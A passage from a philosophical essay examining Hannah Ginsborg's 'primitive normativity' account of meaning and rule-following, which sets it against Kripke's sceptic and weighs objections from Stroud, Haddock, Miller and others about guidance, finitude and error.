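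But it is less clear that "plus" is one of the natural cases. Children usually learn to add two-digit numbers from a teacher who tells them to line up the columns and carry the 1. An adult who works out 68 + 57 this way would defend "125" by repeating the steps, and may have no sense that "125" simply comes next. Ginsborg can say that this adult also takes "125" to fit her past answers, but that attitude is much easier to recognise in a child sorting beads.

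### Why "appropriate" must not mean "correct"

Because Ginsborg explains mistakes in terms of meaning, her account would be circular if taking an answer to be appropriate already involved the idea of a mistake. A speaker who takes "125" to be appropriate, like the child who says "42", need not regard other answers as wrong. We can still call "115" a mistake because we know she was disposed to regard "125" as appropriate, and this explanation doesn't use the idea of a mistake.

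A different worry about circularity arises if the account succeeds. Suppose the child has come to count by twos reliably. By Ginsborg's definition she now grasps the add-two rule, so whenever she takes a number to be appropriate she is also applying the rule. Her sense of appropriateness may then seem to depend on the rule, and so not to be primitive.

Ginsborg replies that every successful reduction has this result. If water is H2O, then wherever there is H2O there is water, but we still explain what water is by describing the molecule, not the other way round. Similarly, the child grasps the rule because she is disposed to count by twos and takes each step to be appropriate. On the rival description, she follows an unspoken rule and takes each step to be appropriate because she grasps it. Ginsborg also doubts that taking one's responses to be appropriate always goes together with grasping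 a rule. A beginner can take some of her steps to be appropriate before she is reliable enough to count as grasping any rule, and a person who finds a cherry tree beautiful never arrives at a rule.

This gives Ginsborg an unusual view of what it is to follow a rule. Boghossian held that rule-following, as we ordinarily understand it, requires an intention to act in accordance with the rule. The counting child has no such intention, but she does more than a parrot that merely behaves as the rule requires.

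The reduction is only partial because it does not reduce the thought that a response is appropriate. Ginsborg uses that one thought to explain how words and concepts get their particular contents.

### Explaining language from outside

The definition of what it is to mean addition by "plus" contains the word "sum", which only someone who already has the concept of addition can understand, so the definition might seem useless as an explanation. Ginsborg addresses this worry in *Inside and Outside Language*, where she argues against the non-reductionist Barry Stroud.

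Stroud follows Wittgenstein in holding that a word has its meaning through its use and that nothing in the mind instructs us how to use it. Ginsborg agrees with both claims. But Stroud also holds that we can describe the relevant use only in terms that already involve meaning. In his view, reporting that the members of a community apply "red" only to red things does not yet specify what "red" means there. We have to add that they use it to mean red, or to say of things that they are red. He concludes that nobody can explain meaning "from outside".

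Ginsborg thinks that this phrase covers two different projects. One is to state the meanings of all our words without using any of those words or their synonyms, so that a person with no language could learn one by following the theory. This is hopeless, because she would need a language to understand the theory. The other is to describe what speakers do, using whatever words we need but never placing them after phrases like "means" or "says that". Compare two remarks about the word "otiose":

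- "Otiose" means functionless.
- She is disposed to apply "otiose" to things that are functionless.

Both remarks use the concept of being functionless, but the second does not presuppose that she has that concept. Ginsborg uses the second to illustrate the form, though she grants that it is implausible as an account of "otiose", since we can't simply observe that a thing has no function. A theory made up of such descriptions could not teach anyone a first language, but it could explain how children acquire one. Ginsborg takes the distinction from McDowell, who drew it in a dispute with Michael Dummett about what a theory of meaning should do. In her view, Stroud shows that the first project is hopeless and wrongly infers that the second is too.

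Stroud is also pessimistic because he agrees with Kripke that the possibility of quaddition shows that facts described without mentioning meaning cannot settle what a speaker means. Ginsborg replies that it shows only that a finite list of past uses cannot settle this. A disposition extends beyond the list, and since it does not guide the speaker, the sceptic has nothing to reinterpret. Stroud also points out how varied our uses of words are. Someone who says "A peacock roaming the garden would certainly enliven the scene" is not applying "peacock" to a bird in front of them. Ginsborg answers that we can at least describe the builder's four-word language in terms of dispositions, and that if the account works there, it could in principle work for the rest of language. This is her weakest reply, because the builder's language contains nothing like "would", so we learn little about how to treat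 that word from success with "Slab".

If these replies succeed, Stroud's arguments do not rule out even pure dispositionalism. Ginsborg thinks that what counts against it is the intuition that the automaton and the hypnotised man do not understand "Slab". She can accommodate that intuition by adding the sense of appropriateness, without assuming that anybody means anything. Her account then explains meaning from outside language, but it still relies on some awareness of how one ought to respond.

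Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, proposed another partial reduction, which explains what a speaker means by her words in terms of her intentions and beliefs. On such a view, we might explain what "plus" means by citing a speaker's intention to get someone to believe that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. This takes thoughts about addition for granted, whereas Ginsborg takes for granted only the thought that a response is appropriate. Robert Brandom, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares with hers, also starts from normative attitudes that he does not reduce. But his norms come from social life and concern what speakers are committed or entitled to say, while Ginsborg's are natural and more basic than reasons.

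Ginsborg does not deny that someone could explain the sense of appropriateness further in psychological terms, for instance as a feeling of satisfaction or compulsion. She objects that this would explain the attitude away, because it could not distinguish between merely having a feeling and having it with the awareness that it is appropriate to the circumstances. A naturalist may deny that there is such a distinction. Ginsborg considers this position defensible, but thinks it does not make sense of meaning as we ordinarily understand it.

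She expects Stroud to object from the other side. He holds that a use of a word can be correct only by conforming to a general practice, so he would probably deny that the assistant can take his response to fit before the word has a meaning. Ginsborg replies by turning to Stroud's first published paper, from 1965, which discusses the natural reactions that make communication possible. When someone points, we look from the wrist towards the fingertip. Ginsborg adds that we also take this to be the direction to look in, and would do so even if we had no idea how other people react to pointing. She suggests that teaching a child to speak gives arbitrary sounds the same power. After his training, the assistant hears "Slab" as calling for a slab, much as he sees a hand as pointing to the left.

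The example supports Ginsborg's claim that such an attitude need not depend on knowledge of a general practice. It is weaker evidence that looking where someone points involves such an attitude at all, since dogs also follow a pointing hand.

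## Is meaning normative if nothing guides the speaker?

Ginsborg adds the sense of appropriateness to a speaker's dispositions because she agrees with Kripke that dispositions alone leave out something normative about meaning. Several philosophers deny that meaning has this normative element. If they are right, dispositionalism never had a normativity problem for the sense of appropriateness to solve. Ginsborg answered them in *Meaning, Understanding and Normativity*, her contribution to an Aristotelian Society symposium. In the other contribution, *Meaning, Justification, and 'Primitive Normativity'*, Haddock (2012) criticised her claims that her account escapes the sceptic's regress and that it shows meaning to be normative in a way that undermines reductive theories.

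### A dilemma about "ought"

Much of the debate concerns a short argument that moves from correctness to obligation. Two of the critics, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, call it "the simple argument" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009):

- If "green" means green for a speaker, then it is correct for her to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
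- Therefore, if "green" means green for a speaker, then she ought to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

In this argument, applying a word means using it to say something of a thing, rather than, for example, to ask a question. Hardly anyone disputes the premise. The conclusion is harder to accept, because it seems to oblige a speaker to call every green thing green, which nobody could do. One could say instead that she ought to apply "green" to a thing *only if* it is green. But then, if the thing is a ripe tomato, it follows only that she has no obligation to call it green, not that she has an obligation not to. Daniel Whiting, who defends the normativity of meaning, replaces "ought" with "may", so that she may call a thing green if and only if it is green.

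The critics, who include Glüer, Wikforss, Anandi Hattiangadi and, in his later work, Boghossian, think that no such repair will help, because calling a use of a word correct doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything. As Ginsborg presents their case, "ought" could mean two things here, and neither raises a problem for a dispositionalist.

The claim that meaning is normative could mean that the speaker has a reason to talk in a certain way. Speakers often have moral and practical reasons to tell the truth and to use words as other people do, but these reasons come from outside meaning. A witness who says that the traffic light was green, knowing that it was red, may have done something wrong, but she has used "green" to mean green, and the lie works only because she has. Boghossian makes a similar point in papers from 2003 and 2005, which Ginsborg discusses in *Going on as one ought*.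 If I mean addition by "+", I should answer "125" only on the assumption that I want to tell the truth. He thinks that belief, unlike assertion, is subject to a norm of aiming at the truth. Someone who knowingly asserts a falsehood has still made an assertion.

Alternatively, "she ought to apply it" could mean that the word is true of the thing. The claim then holds, but a dispositionalist can accept it. David Papineau calls truth "a descriptive property, like car-speed or celibacy". Once "green" means green, it is true of limes and false of ripe tomatoes, even if a disposition gives it that meaning.

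Some defenders of normativity reply that correctness is more than truth. Gideon Rosen points out that when we call a performance of the *Moonlight Sonata* correct, we mean that it has the feature that makes performances of that piece correct, not only that the pianist played certain notes. Similarly, a use of "green" might be true, which is descriptive, and also correct because it is true, which might be normative. Glüer and Wikforss answer that this leaves room for an argument that correctness in the use of words is normative, but does not supply one.

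Ginsborg doesn't rely on Rosen's distinction. She grants that the meaning of "green" gives nobody even a weak reason to say it, and that truth is a descriptive property. But a noise can be true or false only if it has a meaning. So even after we have agreed about truth, we can ask what gives a noise a meaning, and Ginsborg thinks the answer involves an "ought" that the critics have overlooked.

### What the assistant understands

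Ginsborg thinks the automaton and the hypnotised man mean nothing by the sound "Slab", even though they can match everything the builder's assistant does with it, because they lack understanding. Someone who means slab by "slab" also understands the word to mean slab, and she doubts a dispositionalist can explain this.

For the dispositionalist, the fact that "slab" means slab when the assistant says it consists in his tendency to apply it to slabs. So it seems he would have to recognise this tendency to understand the word. But having a tendency doesn't put a person in a position to recognise it; someone can be disposed to blush at compliments without knowing it.

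The dispositionalist may reply that the assistant might grasp what "slab" means without grasping the disposition that constitutes its meaning, just as you can recognise water without recognising it as H2O. Ginsborg answers that a lake can be water whether or not anyone recognises that it is, so the chemistry has to explain only why it is water. A disposition, however, would have to explain both why "slab" means slab and how the speaker recognises that it does.

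Ginsborg thinks the dispositionalist does best to ask what else understanding could be. If the assistant understood "slab" by having the sentence "'Slab' means slab" in his mind, he would have to understand that sentence too, and the same goes for any instruction in his mind about what to say. It is simpler to say that his understanding just is his disposition, and the philosopher Paul Horwich suggests something like this.

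Ginsborg offers the sense of appropriateness as another option. If the assistant, unlike the automaton, takes what he does to fit the sound "slab", he understands the word without having a sentence or an instruction in his mind.

A dispositionalist might try to explain the same attitude without assuming a primitive "ought". Suppose the assistant's dispositions are enough for him to mean slab by "slab", and therefore to grasp that it means slab. He uncovers a stone, sees that it is a slab and says "Slab". He can work out that what he said is true, and so he takes it to be correct, where "correct" just means true.

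Ginsborg objects that the assistant cannot work this out. To do it explicitly, he must understand a sentence like "'Slab' means slab", which is too much to expect of a man with four words. If he does it implicitly, the steps are not distinct, because in saying "Slab" and meaning slab by it he already accepts that the stone is a slab, and accepting that "Slab" is true adds nothing. Saying that he takes his word to be correct would then mean only that he utters it. This is a good objection to deriving the attitude from truth, but it leaves open whether the assistant needs the attitude at all.

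### Why Ginsborg drops guidance

Kripke made the stronger claim that the fact of my meaning addition must "tell me what I ought to do in each new instance". He also wrote that when I compute 68 + 57, I follow directions I gave myself earlier. Ginsborg thinks Kripke was so sure that dispositionalism fails because he thought speakers are guided by something they grasp that tells them how to use a word. A disposition can cause a speaker to say "125", but it can't guide her in this way.

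Ginsborg agrees with many critics that Kripke was not entitled to demand that meaning guide the speaker. One reason is that guidance isn't part of our ordinary idea of meaning. In *Going on as one ought*, Ginsborg observes that the demand seems less strange than it is because Kripke's example is a calculation, and people do sometimes calculate by following directions. But Kripke intends it to cover language in general, including calling something a table, and few people would say that they follow directions to do that. Insisting on guidance therefore assumes a philosophical theory of meaning, which a dispositionalist is entitled to reject.

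The demand also leads back to the regress. Nothing can guide a speaker unless it already has a meaning, which we would then have to explain. Ginsborg finds this lesson in section 186 of the *Philosophical Investigations*. Wittgenstein's interlocutor holds that the right step in a series is the one that accords with the order as the teacher meant it. Wittgenstein asks whether the teacher, when he gave the order, was thinking that the pupil should write 1002 after 1000, 1868 after 1866, and 100036 after 100034. The teacher could not have had every such step in mind to consult. In his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein imagines someone continuing a pattern who says, "It may be boring, but there is no doubt what I have to do". Wittgenstein then asks why we should look for a source of this certainty, and whether it isn't enough that it exists.

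Most of the critics also drop the idea that something guides the speaker. Ginsborg thinks they should have kept the requirement that the speaker herself have some awareness of how she ought to use the word. She can have this awareness without grasping anything that guides her use of it.

### An "ought" for speakers only

Ginsborg concludes that this "ought" belongs to the point of view of someone who uses the word. Suppose you say, "People ought to apply 'happy' to things that are happy". If you are speaking as a user of the English word, you express your sense that the word fits some things and not others. But German speakers also use "happy", and you might instead be describing how they use it, perhaps to contrast it with "hell", which means "bright" in German. Then your "ought" may mean only that Germans who use the word differently will confuse their friends or say false things, and a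 dispositionalist can accept that.

Ginsborg thinks the critics always hear "ought" as we do when we describe someone else's language, so they naturally conclude that it must refer either to reasons or to truth. You use the "ought" that dispositionalism leaves out only when you express your own attitude to your own word.

Ginsborg therefore holds that if a speaker means green by "green", it follows that the speaker *takes it* that she ought to apply the word to green things, but not, in general, that she ought to. Similarly, on Ginsborg's account, someone who means quaddition by "+" without knowing it is wrong to think that she ought to say "5".

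Ginsborg doesn't need the simple argument, so even if the critics have refuted it, they haven't refuted her. Glüer and Wikforss distinguish norms that follow from a word's having a meaning from norms that give it a meaning. The simple argument concerns norms that follow from meaning, while Ginsborg counts the normativity she finds in Wittgenstein among the norms that come before it. But she still has to show that a norm of her kind withstands the sceptic's challenge and poses a problem for reductive theories, and Haddock disputes both claims.

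### Haddock on the regress

Ginsborg aims to stop the regress of interpretations with an attitude that involves no interpretation. Haddock questions whether this attitude is safe from the sceptic. As Reiland reports the worry, the sceptic can ask what makes it the case that a speaker takes her response to be correct rather than *quorrect*, where taking a response to be quorrect means taking it to be correct until some time *t* and not correct after that. If *t* is still in the future, everything the speaker has said, done and felt in using the word fits both descriptions.

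Ginsborg answers the worry about "quappropriate" by saying that the counting child never gave herself a rule containing the word. This works against a sceptic who asks which rule the child was following, but "quorrect" raises a different question. Ginsborg insists that taking a response to be correct is a thought and not a mere feeling, so we can ask what makes it the thought it is. If the answer is that the speaker is disposed to have it in certain circumstances, then a disposition fixes the content of a thought, and the sceptic's objections to dispositionalism apply again to this thought. If the answer is that she takes the thought itself to be appropriate, we need another attitude to explain that attitude, and so on.

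According to Reiland, Ginsborg's reply is that the concept of correctness is a special case that the sceptic can't reinterpret in this way. He thinks she needs to say more, and suggests that she might treat the concept as innate and give an evolutionary account of why we have it, as the philosopher Tyler Burge does for some basic representations, such as that of a body. This would explain why human beings have such an attitude, but it may not answer the sceptic. Natural selection has worked only on creatures that lived before *t*, and until then taking things to be quorrect would have served them equally well.

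Ginsborg could also point out that the assistant thinks only that *this*, what he is doing, fits *that*, what he heard. The thought concerns one response on one occasion, and the correct and the quorrect differ only over later occasions. In this respect it differs from "plus", which has to cover infinitely many sums. But this doesn't remove the problem, because the assistant means slab only if he is disposed to have the same thought each time he hears the word, and the sceptic will ask what makes it the same.

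The remaining option is to accept this one thought as basic, which Ginsborg does openly, since she claims only a partial reduction. But then she can no longer complain that non-reductionists simply refuse to answer the sceptic. She refuses only once, but the sceptic's question about "quorrect" has the same form as his question about "plus", and she has to explain why only the question about "plus" deserves an answer.

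### Does the "ought" undermine reductive theories?

Haddock also criticises the claim that primitive normativity undermines reductive theories of content, which explain in purely naturalistic terms what words and thoughts are about. Much depends on what it is to *take* a response to be correct, and Haddock discusses two interpretations that Reiland sets out. The speaker might be detecting a correctness that her response has anyway, in which case she can be right or wrong about it. Or she might be making the response correct by taking it to be so, as an umpire's call makes a batter out.

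If speakers made their responses correct, the unknowing quadder couldn't be wrong to think that "5" fits her earlier answers. Ginsborg holds that the quadder is wrong, so Ginsborg seems to need the view that speakers detect which responses are correct. That view commits her to facts about which responses fit, and these facts must hold before anybody means anything. If such facts exist and naturalists can't explain them, naturalists have a problem.

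But it isn't obvious that the problem concerns meaning. On Ginsborg's account, the quadder means quaddition because she takes "5" to fit, although it doesn't. Her attitude contributes to what she means whether or not it is accurate, so a reductionist can accept the attitude and deny that anything ever really fits. Similarly, an anthropologist can explain a ritual by the villagers' belief that their ancestors' ghosts will visit that night, even if there are no ghosts.

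The reductionist then only has to explain how a speaker can *think* that a response is as it ought to be. Some philosophers believe they can explain such thoughts. Allan Gibbard, as Ginsborg notes, accepts that meaning is normative and holds that this is compatible with naturalism. If his project succeeds, it seems that Ginsborg's account of meaning could become part of a naturalistic theory.

The last pages of Ginsborg's 2012 paper suggest how she would respond. We are speakers as well as observers, and our own use of words commits us to "oughts" that we can't replace with descriptions. This seems right about what it is like to use a language. I can't sincerely say "green" of a lime while regarding every other noise as fitting it equally well. Speakers can't do without the thought that their words are appropriate, but it doesn't follow that nobody can explain how they come to have it. So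 Ginsborg has found a reading of "ought" that the critics missed, and their dilemma fails. To show that naturalism fails, she needs the further premise that no naturalistic theory can explain the thought of appropriateness. She supports it by claiming that a theory that replaces the thought with feelings leaves out the speaker's awareness that what she does fits.

### Miller's defence of guidance

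Alexander Miller, who has defended non-reductionism against the sceptic, argues in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* that Ginsborg is wrong to reject the idea that a speaker's understanding of an expression guides her use of it.

Ginsborg's case against guidance assumes that being guided means consulting something. But we also say that a carpenter's knowledge of wood guides her hand, and we don't suppose that she consults it. If understanding can guide a speaker in this way, the regress gives no reason to deny that it does.

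The case of deliberate misuse supports Miller's side. Reiland imagines someone who sees what he takes to be a table and says "artwork" to deceive his listener. He uses "artwork" with its usual meaning, or the deception would fail. But he isn't exercising his disposition to say "artwork" when he sees artworks, and he doesn't take the word to fit what he sees. He seems to choose the word by relying on his understanding of it. Reiland concludes that Ginsborg's account is best taken as an account of conceptual thought and of activities such as continuing a series, where deliberate misuse isn't possible.

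Ginsborg could answer that "artwork" gets its meaning from the occasions when the man uses it sincerely, and that he exploits this meaning when he lies. Her definition requires the speaker to take *each* use to be appropriate, so she would have to limit this requirement to uses in which he exercises the disposition. This small change would still leave her without an account of how he can draw on a meaning that consists in one set of responses when he is deciding to do something else.

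Defenders of guidance also face a difficulty, which doesn't depend on reductionism. In Boghossian's example, you intend to answer every email as soon as you receive it, notice that you have just received one, and conclude that you should answer it now. Drawing this conclusion is an inference. But Boghossian thinks that inferring means following a rule, roughly that from "if C, do A" and "C" you must conclude "do A". Applying that rule takes another inference, and so on, so the process never gets started.

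Crispin Wright reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that if a rule guides you, you must be able to recognise that the circumstances call for it without relying on the rule itself. A rule about email can meet this condition, but a rule for using basic words can't, because you would need the relevant concepts before you had any language. Wright concludes that in the basic case we "are not really guided by" anything.

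Miller replies that the inference is unnecessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a person with the right training applies a rule directly, without a further rule about how to apply it. In later work he adds that to understand an expression is to intend to use one's ability with it in accordance with its standard of correctness, and that nobody can explain the content of this intention in more basic terms. Reiland finds the appeal to training unsatisfactory. When you conclude from your intention and the new email that you should answer, you seem to treat the intention and the email as *supporting* that conclusion, and a causal transition backed by training doesn't capture this.

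Miller and Ginsborg disagree about guidance, but their views are closer than this makes them seem. Both think that the trained speaker responds at once, without interpreting anything, and that this response is more than a reflex. For Miller, this is because the speaker is applying a standard she understands. For Ginsborg, it is because the speaker takes the response to fit. Miller's description is closer to common sense, since we say that people choose words because of what the words mean. But if the standard leads the speaker only where her training would have taken her anyway, it is fair to ask what its guidance adds. To answer, Miller would have to explain what understanding a standard consists in, and on his view that can't be done in more basic terms.

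José Zalabardo reads Kripke's sceptic as asking for a fact that the speaker can consciously engage with when she decides how to answer. *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* (2024), in which Miller returns to the debate, describes this reading as one of several that place epistemological conditions on what the meaning fact could be. A defender of guidance might take a middle position by dropping the word "consciously". Perhaps what you know about the meaning of "blue" guides you tacitly, as your knowledge of grammar does when you reject a badly formed sentence without being able to state the rule it breaks.

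Appealing to tacit knowledge keeps the ordinary idea that people call the sky "blue" because of what the word means, without implausibly picturing speakers as looking up instructions. It would be a serious rival to Ginsborg's account if tacit knowledge could also do the other job Kripke gave to guidance, showing that "125" is not an arbitrary answer from the speaker's own point of view. That is doubtful, because Ginsborg's point about subpersonal rules seems to apply to tacit knowledge too. Tacit knowledge may explain what a speaker says, but it can't be her ground for taking her answer to be right if she has no access to it.

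### Is the attitude idle?

On Ginsborg's account, a speaker's sense that a response is appropriate neither guides nor causes the response. A builder's assistant who lost this sense overnight but kept his dispositions would therefore still bring the right stones the next morning. One may wonder why a theory of meaning should mention this sense.

A related complaint, which Reiland attributes to Lauer's *Concepts, Normativity, and Self-Knowledge*, is that the attitude doesn't even make the response less blind. From her own point of view, the speaker has a response and a conviction that it is right, and she can't explain or justify either. But people who understand a word usually feel that they can see why it applies.

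Ginsborg can answer the charge of idleness by separating the question of why the assistant brings a slab from the question of what makes his bringing it an intelligent response to a word. His disposition explains why he brings the slab, but what makes the response intelligent need not be a cause of his movements. Similarly, a groom and an actor playing a groom may say "I do" in the same voice, and what makes only the groom married does not cause his lips to move.

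The attitude may also affect what happens next, even if it doesn't affect the response itself. If the builder shakes his head when he sees the slab, an assistant who took the slab to be what the shout called for will be surprised. He may insist that he was right, or go back and look at the stone again. These reactions make sense in someone who thought he was doing the right thing, and they would make it easier to tell him apart from the automaton.

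However, an engineer could build an automaton that looks again when the builder shakes his head, and a dispositionalist will say that the assistant has more dispositions than we first supposed. So Ginsborg has to treat the surprise and the second look as evidence of the attitude, not as what it consists in, and assume that the attitude is something more than these responses.

Ginsborg's objection to the truth-based dispositionalist might seem to count against her own view. She argued that if the assistant accepts only implicitly that "Slab" is true, his accepting it is no different from his saying it. But she allows that his sense of appropriateness need only be potential. When he says "Slab" routinely while thinking about lunch, it is hard to see how his taking the word to fit differs from his saying it.

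The best answer is that the attitude Ginsborg describes can be absent when the behaviour is present. On the dispositionalist's view, the assistant means slab once he has his dispositions, and saying "Slab" with that meaning is already accepting that it is true, so nothing could have the dispositions and fail to accept it. On Ginsborg's view, the automaton has the dispositions but doesn't take its responses to fit anything, so the attitude distinguishes two cases that are otherwise alike. Whether this difference is real depends on our judgement about the automaton. A dispositionalist who thinks that a man differs from an automaton only in how many other things he can do will see nothing here for the attitude to explain.

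## Do a speaker's dispositions single out one meaning?

On Ginsborg's account, a speaker who means addition by "plus" and a speaker who means quaddition have the same attitude to their answers, so only their dispositions can make one an adder and the other a quadder, as Ginsborg accepts. Her account takes for granted only the content of the attitude itself, and she describes all other contents as "constructed" from dispositions that we can describe without mentioning meaning.

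Ginsborg therefore needs dispositions to do everything a dispositionalist needs them to do, except supply the "ought". If a person's dispositions fit two functions equally well, attaching the same attitude to every answer doesn't settle which function the person means. The finitude objection, that dispositions run out, and the error objection, that they include dispositions to make mistakes, threaten her account as much as the dispositionalist's. Ginsborg sets both objections aside in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* and answers them in *Inside and Outside Language*.

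### Glass and salt

Ginsborg's defence starts from Simon Blackburn's 1984 reply to Kripke. Nobody could ever break a glass on Alpha Centauri, because it would decay on the way there, but we don't take this to limit its fragility. By the same reasoning, a person can be disposed to give the sum of any two numbers, even though she would die before she finished reading most of them.

Kripke might answer that no evidence could justify ascribing such a disposition, because a person's answers always fit some quus-like alternative as well. Ginsborg replies that the same is true of the glass. Every observed breakage fits the hypothesis that glasses are disposed to break in circumstances we can observe and to vaporise in all others, but nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that glasses are fragile. So anyone who uses this argument against the adder has to be a sceptic about dispositions in general,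 whereas Kripke's problem was meant to be specific to meaning.

She treats mistakes in the same way. When salt doesn't dissolve in saturated water or in a strong electric field, we say that something has stopped it from doing what it is disposed to do. Salt's other dispositions sometimes get in the way. Likewise, a person may be disposed to give the sum and also prone to forget to carry. If they answer "115" to 68 + 57, their forgetfulness has kept the disposition to give the sum from showing.

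Kripke insisted that the dispositionalist say, without mentioning addition, what counts as getting in the way, because he wanted a way to read off the function from the speaker's answers. In his version of the theory, what I mean by "f" is the function φ such that, when asked for f(m, n), I am disposed to reply with a numeral for φ(m, n). The dispositionalist can't then define ideal conditions as those in which I give the sum, since that would assume the function the answers are supposed to identify.

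Ginsborg thinks Kripke demanded a recipe only because he assumed that whatever constitutes meaning must be able to instruct the speaker. "Give the sum" can't instruct someone who doesn't yet know what a sum is. But dispositions don't instruct anybody, so Ginsborg thinks a circular description of them is harmless. The ideal conditions for a glass to show its fragility are, roughly, those in which it breaks when struck, and we accept this description even though we can't list the conditions more exactly. Similarly, the ideal conditions for the disposition to give the sum are those in which the person gives the sum. "Giving the sum" here means uttering a numeral that stands for it, which a person can do without understanding the word "sum".

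This is a good answer to the demand for a recipe. But a circular description specifies only which behavior a disposition would produce. We also need to know whether the person has that disposition for numbers she can't handle, and why it, rather than another disposition she has, should fix what she means.

### Numbers that nobody could add

Miller argues in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* that Ginsborg's solution depends on an inadequate response to the finitude objection. The most direct case against that response is a point Boghossian made in 2015, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses against Blackburn. We can imagine a glass breaking on Alpha Centauri without imagining it as a different sort of thing, because it would have the same physical structure there. If a glass with that structure would break there, then the glass on your table is disposed to break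 there too. But a person can't add numbers beyond a certain size and remain the finite creature she is. She might need a brain as big as the universe. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks she therefore has the potential to become world champion.

The comparison with salt fails for the same reason. If you move a grain of salt from saturated water to fresh water, the same grain dissolves, so the obstacle was in the water, whereas the obstacle to working out the very long sum is the person.

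We can apply this to Ginsborg's two conditions. A trillion-digit numeral would take more than three thousand years to read at ten digits a second. Let *remote quaddition* be the function that equals the sum of two numbers when both have fewer than a trillion digits, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose a woman answers ordinary "plus" questions flawlessly. Each answer is both the sum and the result of remote quaddition, so when she takes each one to be appropriate, her attitude fits both functions too. Once the numbers are long enough, she gives no answer, so there is none that she takes to be appropriate. Ginsborg relies here on a speaker's disposition to regard each answer as appropriate when the question comes up. But the woman can no more regard a trillion-digit numeral as the correct answer than she can say it. Ginsborg's account therefore gives us no reason to say that she means addition rather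 than remote quaddition.

The woman might protest that she can handle some enormous numbers because they have short names. She knows that ten to the power of a trillion, added to itself, is twice ten to the power of a trillion, not 5. But only finitely many expressions are short enough for a human being to take in, so all but finitely many numbers have no name she could ever use. The sceptic can make his function depart from addition only for those. She might also point out that she accepts the general statement that adding two positive numbers always gives a larger one, which is false of remote quaddition. But it is false only if "numbers" covers the ones she cannot name, and the sceptic will ask what about her use of "numbers" makes it cover them.

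Blackburn's proposal for very large numbers is more promising than the comparison with glass. He suggests that the answer a person would accept is the one she would reach by repeating, however many times, procedures that she is disposed to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that using a procedure is already following a rule, which is what the dispositionalist has to explain. That is true of the word "procedure", but we may be able to describe the steps without it. People adding on paper deal with one column at a time, and each column contains two digits and perhaps a carried 1. That makes two hundred possible cases, all of them easy. What a person writes under a column needn't depend on how many columns there are. If a trillion-digit sum were written on an enormous strip of paper, she could work on it for an hour, and a long relay of people like her could finish it. None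 of them would need a bigger brain, so this looks much more like taking the same glass to another place.

The reply solves only part of the problem. Some numbers are too long for any relay, since the universe doesn't contain enough paper. Even when a relay could finish, no member is disposed to give the resulting answer. Ginsborg faces a further problem, because each member takes the digits they write to be appropriate, but nobody takes the finished answer to fit earlier answers to "plus" questions. What they mean by "plus" would depend on a written method that a teacher taught them, whereas Ginsborg hoped to base it on what comes naturally after training by example.

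The finitude objection is weaker against a word like "green". A lime in a distant galaxy is out of reach only because of where it is. If the speaker were standing next to it, with the eyes and brain she has now, she would call it green and take the word to fit. So the comparison with glass supports Ginsborg's account well for words children learn by sorting things, but poorly for "plus", the example in Kripke's puzzle.

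### Mistakes that feel right

Ginsborg's account of mistakes has to cover people who forget to carry, don't notice, and so regard "115" as appropriate when they write it. She has to say that such a speaker also had a disposition to regard "125" as appropriate, and that this disposition determines what the speaker means even though it was not operating.

This is plausible for an occasional slip. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, Miller recalls Crispin Wright's comparison of meaning something with having a trait such as courage. If a soldier runs away at the first sight of the enemy, we conclude that he wasn't brave, unless there is some suitable explanation. Likewise, someone who confidently answers "5" whenever the numbers pass a certain size didn't mean addition, unless we can explain the answers otherwise. For the person who writes "115", there often is another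 explanation, such as that she was tired or the telephone rang. We can describe these causes without mentioning what she means, just as we can describe saturated water without mentioning what salt is disposed to do.

Kripke's harder case is a person who regularly forgets to carry. Of the hundred ways to pair two final digits, forty-five add up to ten or more, so someone who never carries will get 45 per cent of two-digit sums wrong. With three-digit numbers she has two chances to go wrong, so about 70 per cent of her answers will not be the sum, and she is perfectly happy with those answers.

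Ginsborg's circular description of dispositions doesn't help here, because it can be given for both functions. Suppose this person sometimes carries, when she is concentrating hard. We can say she is disposed to give the sum and that conditions are ideal when she remembers to carry, but we can equally say she is disposed to add without carrying, that conditions are ideal when she leaves out the 1, and that her concentration interferes.

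Salt is disposed to dissolve in fresh water and to stay solid in saturated water, and we don't have to decide which of these is its real disposition. We do have to decide which of the speaker's dispositions shows what she means, because "115" is a mistake if she means addition and correct if she means addition without carrying. We can't use her sense of appropriateness to decide, because it accompanies her answers in both moods.

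Ginsborg also can't explain why "115" is a mistake by saying that "125" is what really fits the speaker's past answers. On her account, someone who unknowingly means quaddition is correct to answer "5", although "5" doesn't fit his past answers. So whether an answer really fits the past ones is not what makes it correct in the speaker's own language.

A better idea is to ask what the speaker would accept on reflection. If we show her the columns again, she will probably say "Oh, I forgot the 1" and withdraw "115". Ginsborg allows the sense of appropriateness to be merely potential, so she could count the verdict a speaker would reach on a second look. That verdict is usually better evidence of what the speaker means than a hurried answer.

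But second thoughts can be worse than first ones. A nervous pupil who has correctly said "125" may switch to "115" because the teacher raised an eyebrow. If only careful reflection counts, we have to say what makes reflection careful, and defining it as the kind that leads to the sum would presuppose that the speaker means addition. The content of the reflection matters too. A speaker who says "I forgot the 1" is referring to a method that she knows and failed to follow. If her knowledge of the method is what makes "115" a mistake, a rule that she already grasps has settled the matter, and the primitive attitude has contributed nothing.

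The sorting child is in a better position. She might put a blue spoon among the green things at dusk, then see it there in the morning and take it out. Her second look doesn't involve a rule. We still need a reason to trust her morning verdict over her evening one, and it can't be that she is right in the morning, because we are trying to explain what makes her right. A dispositionalist might say instead that her daylight verdicts are more stable, because she will keep giving the same one however often she looks.

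### Warren on stable dispositions

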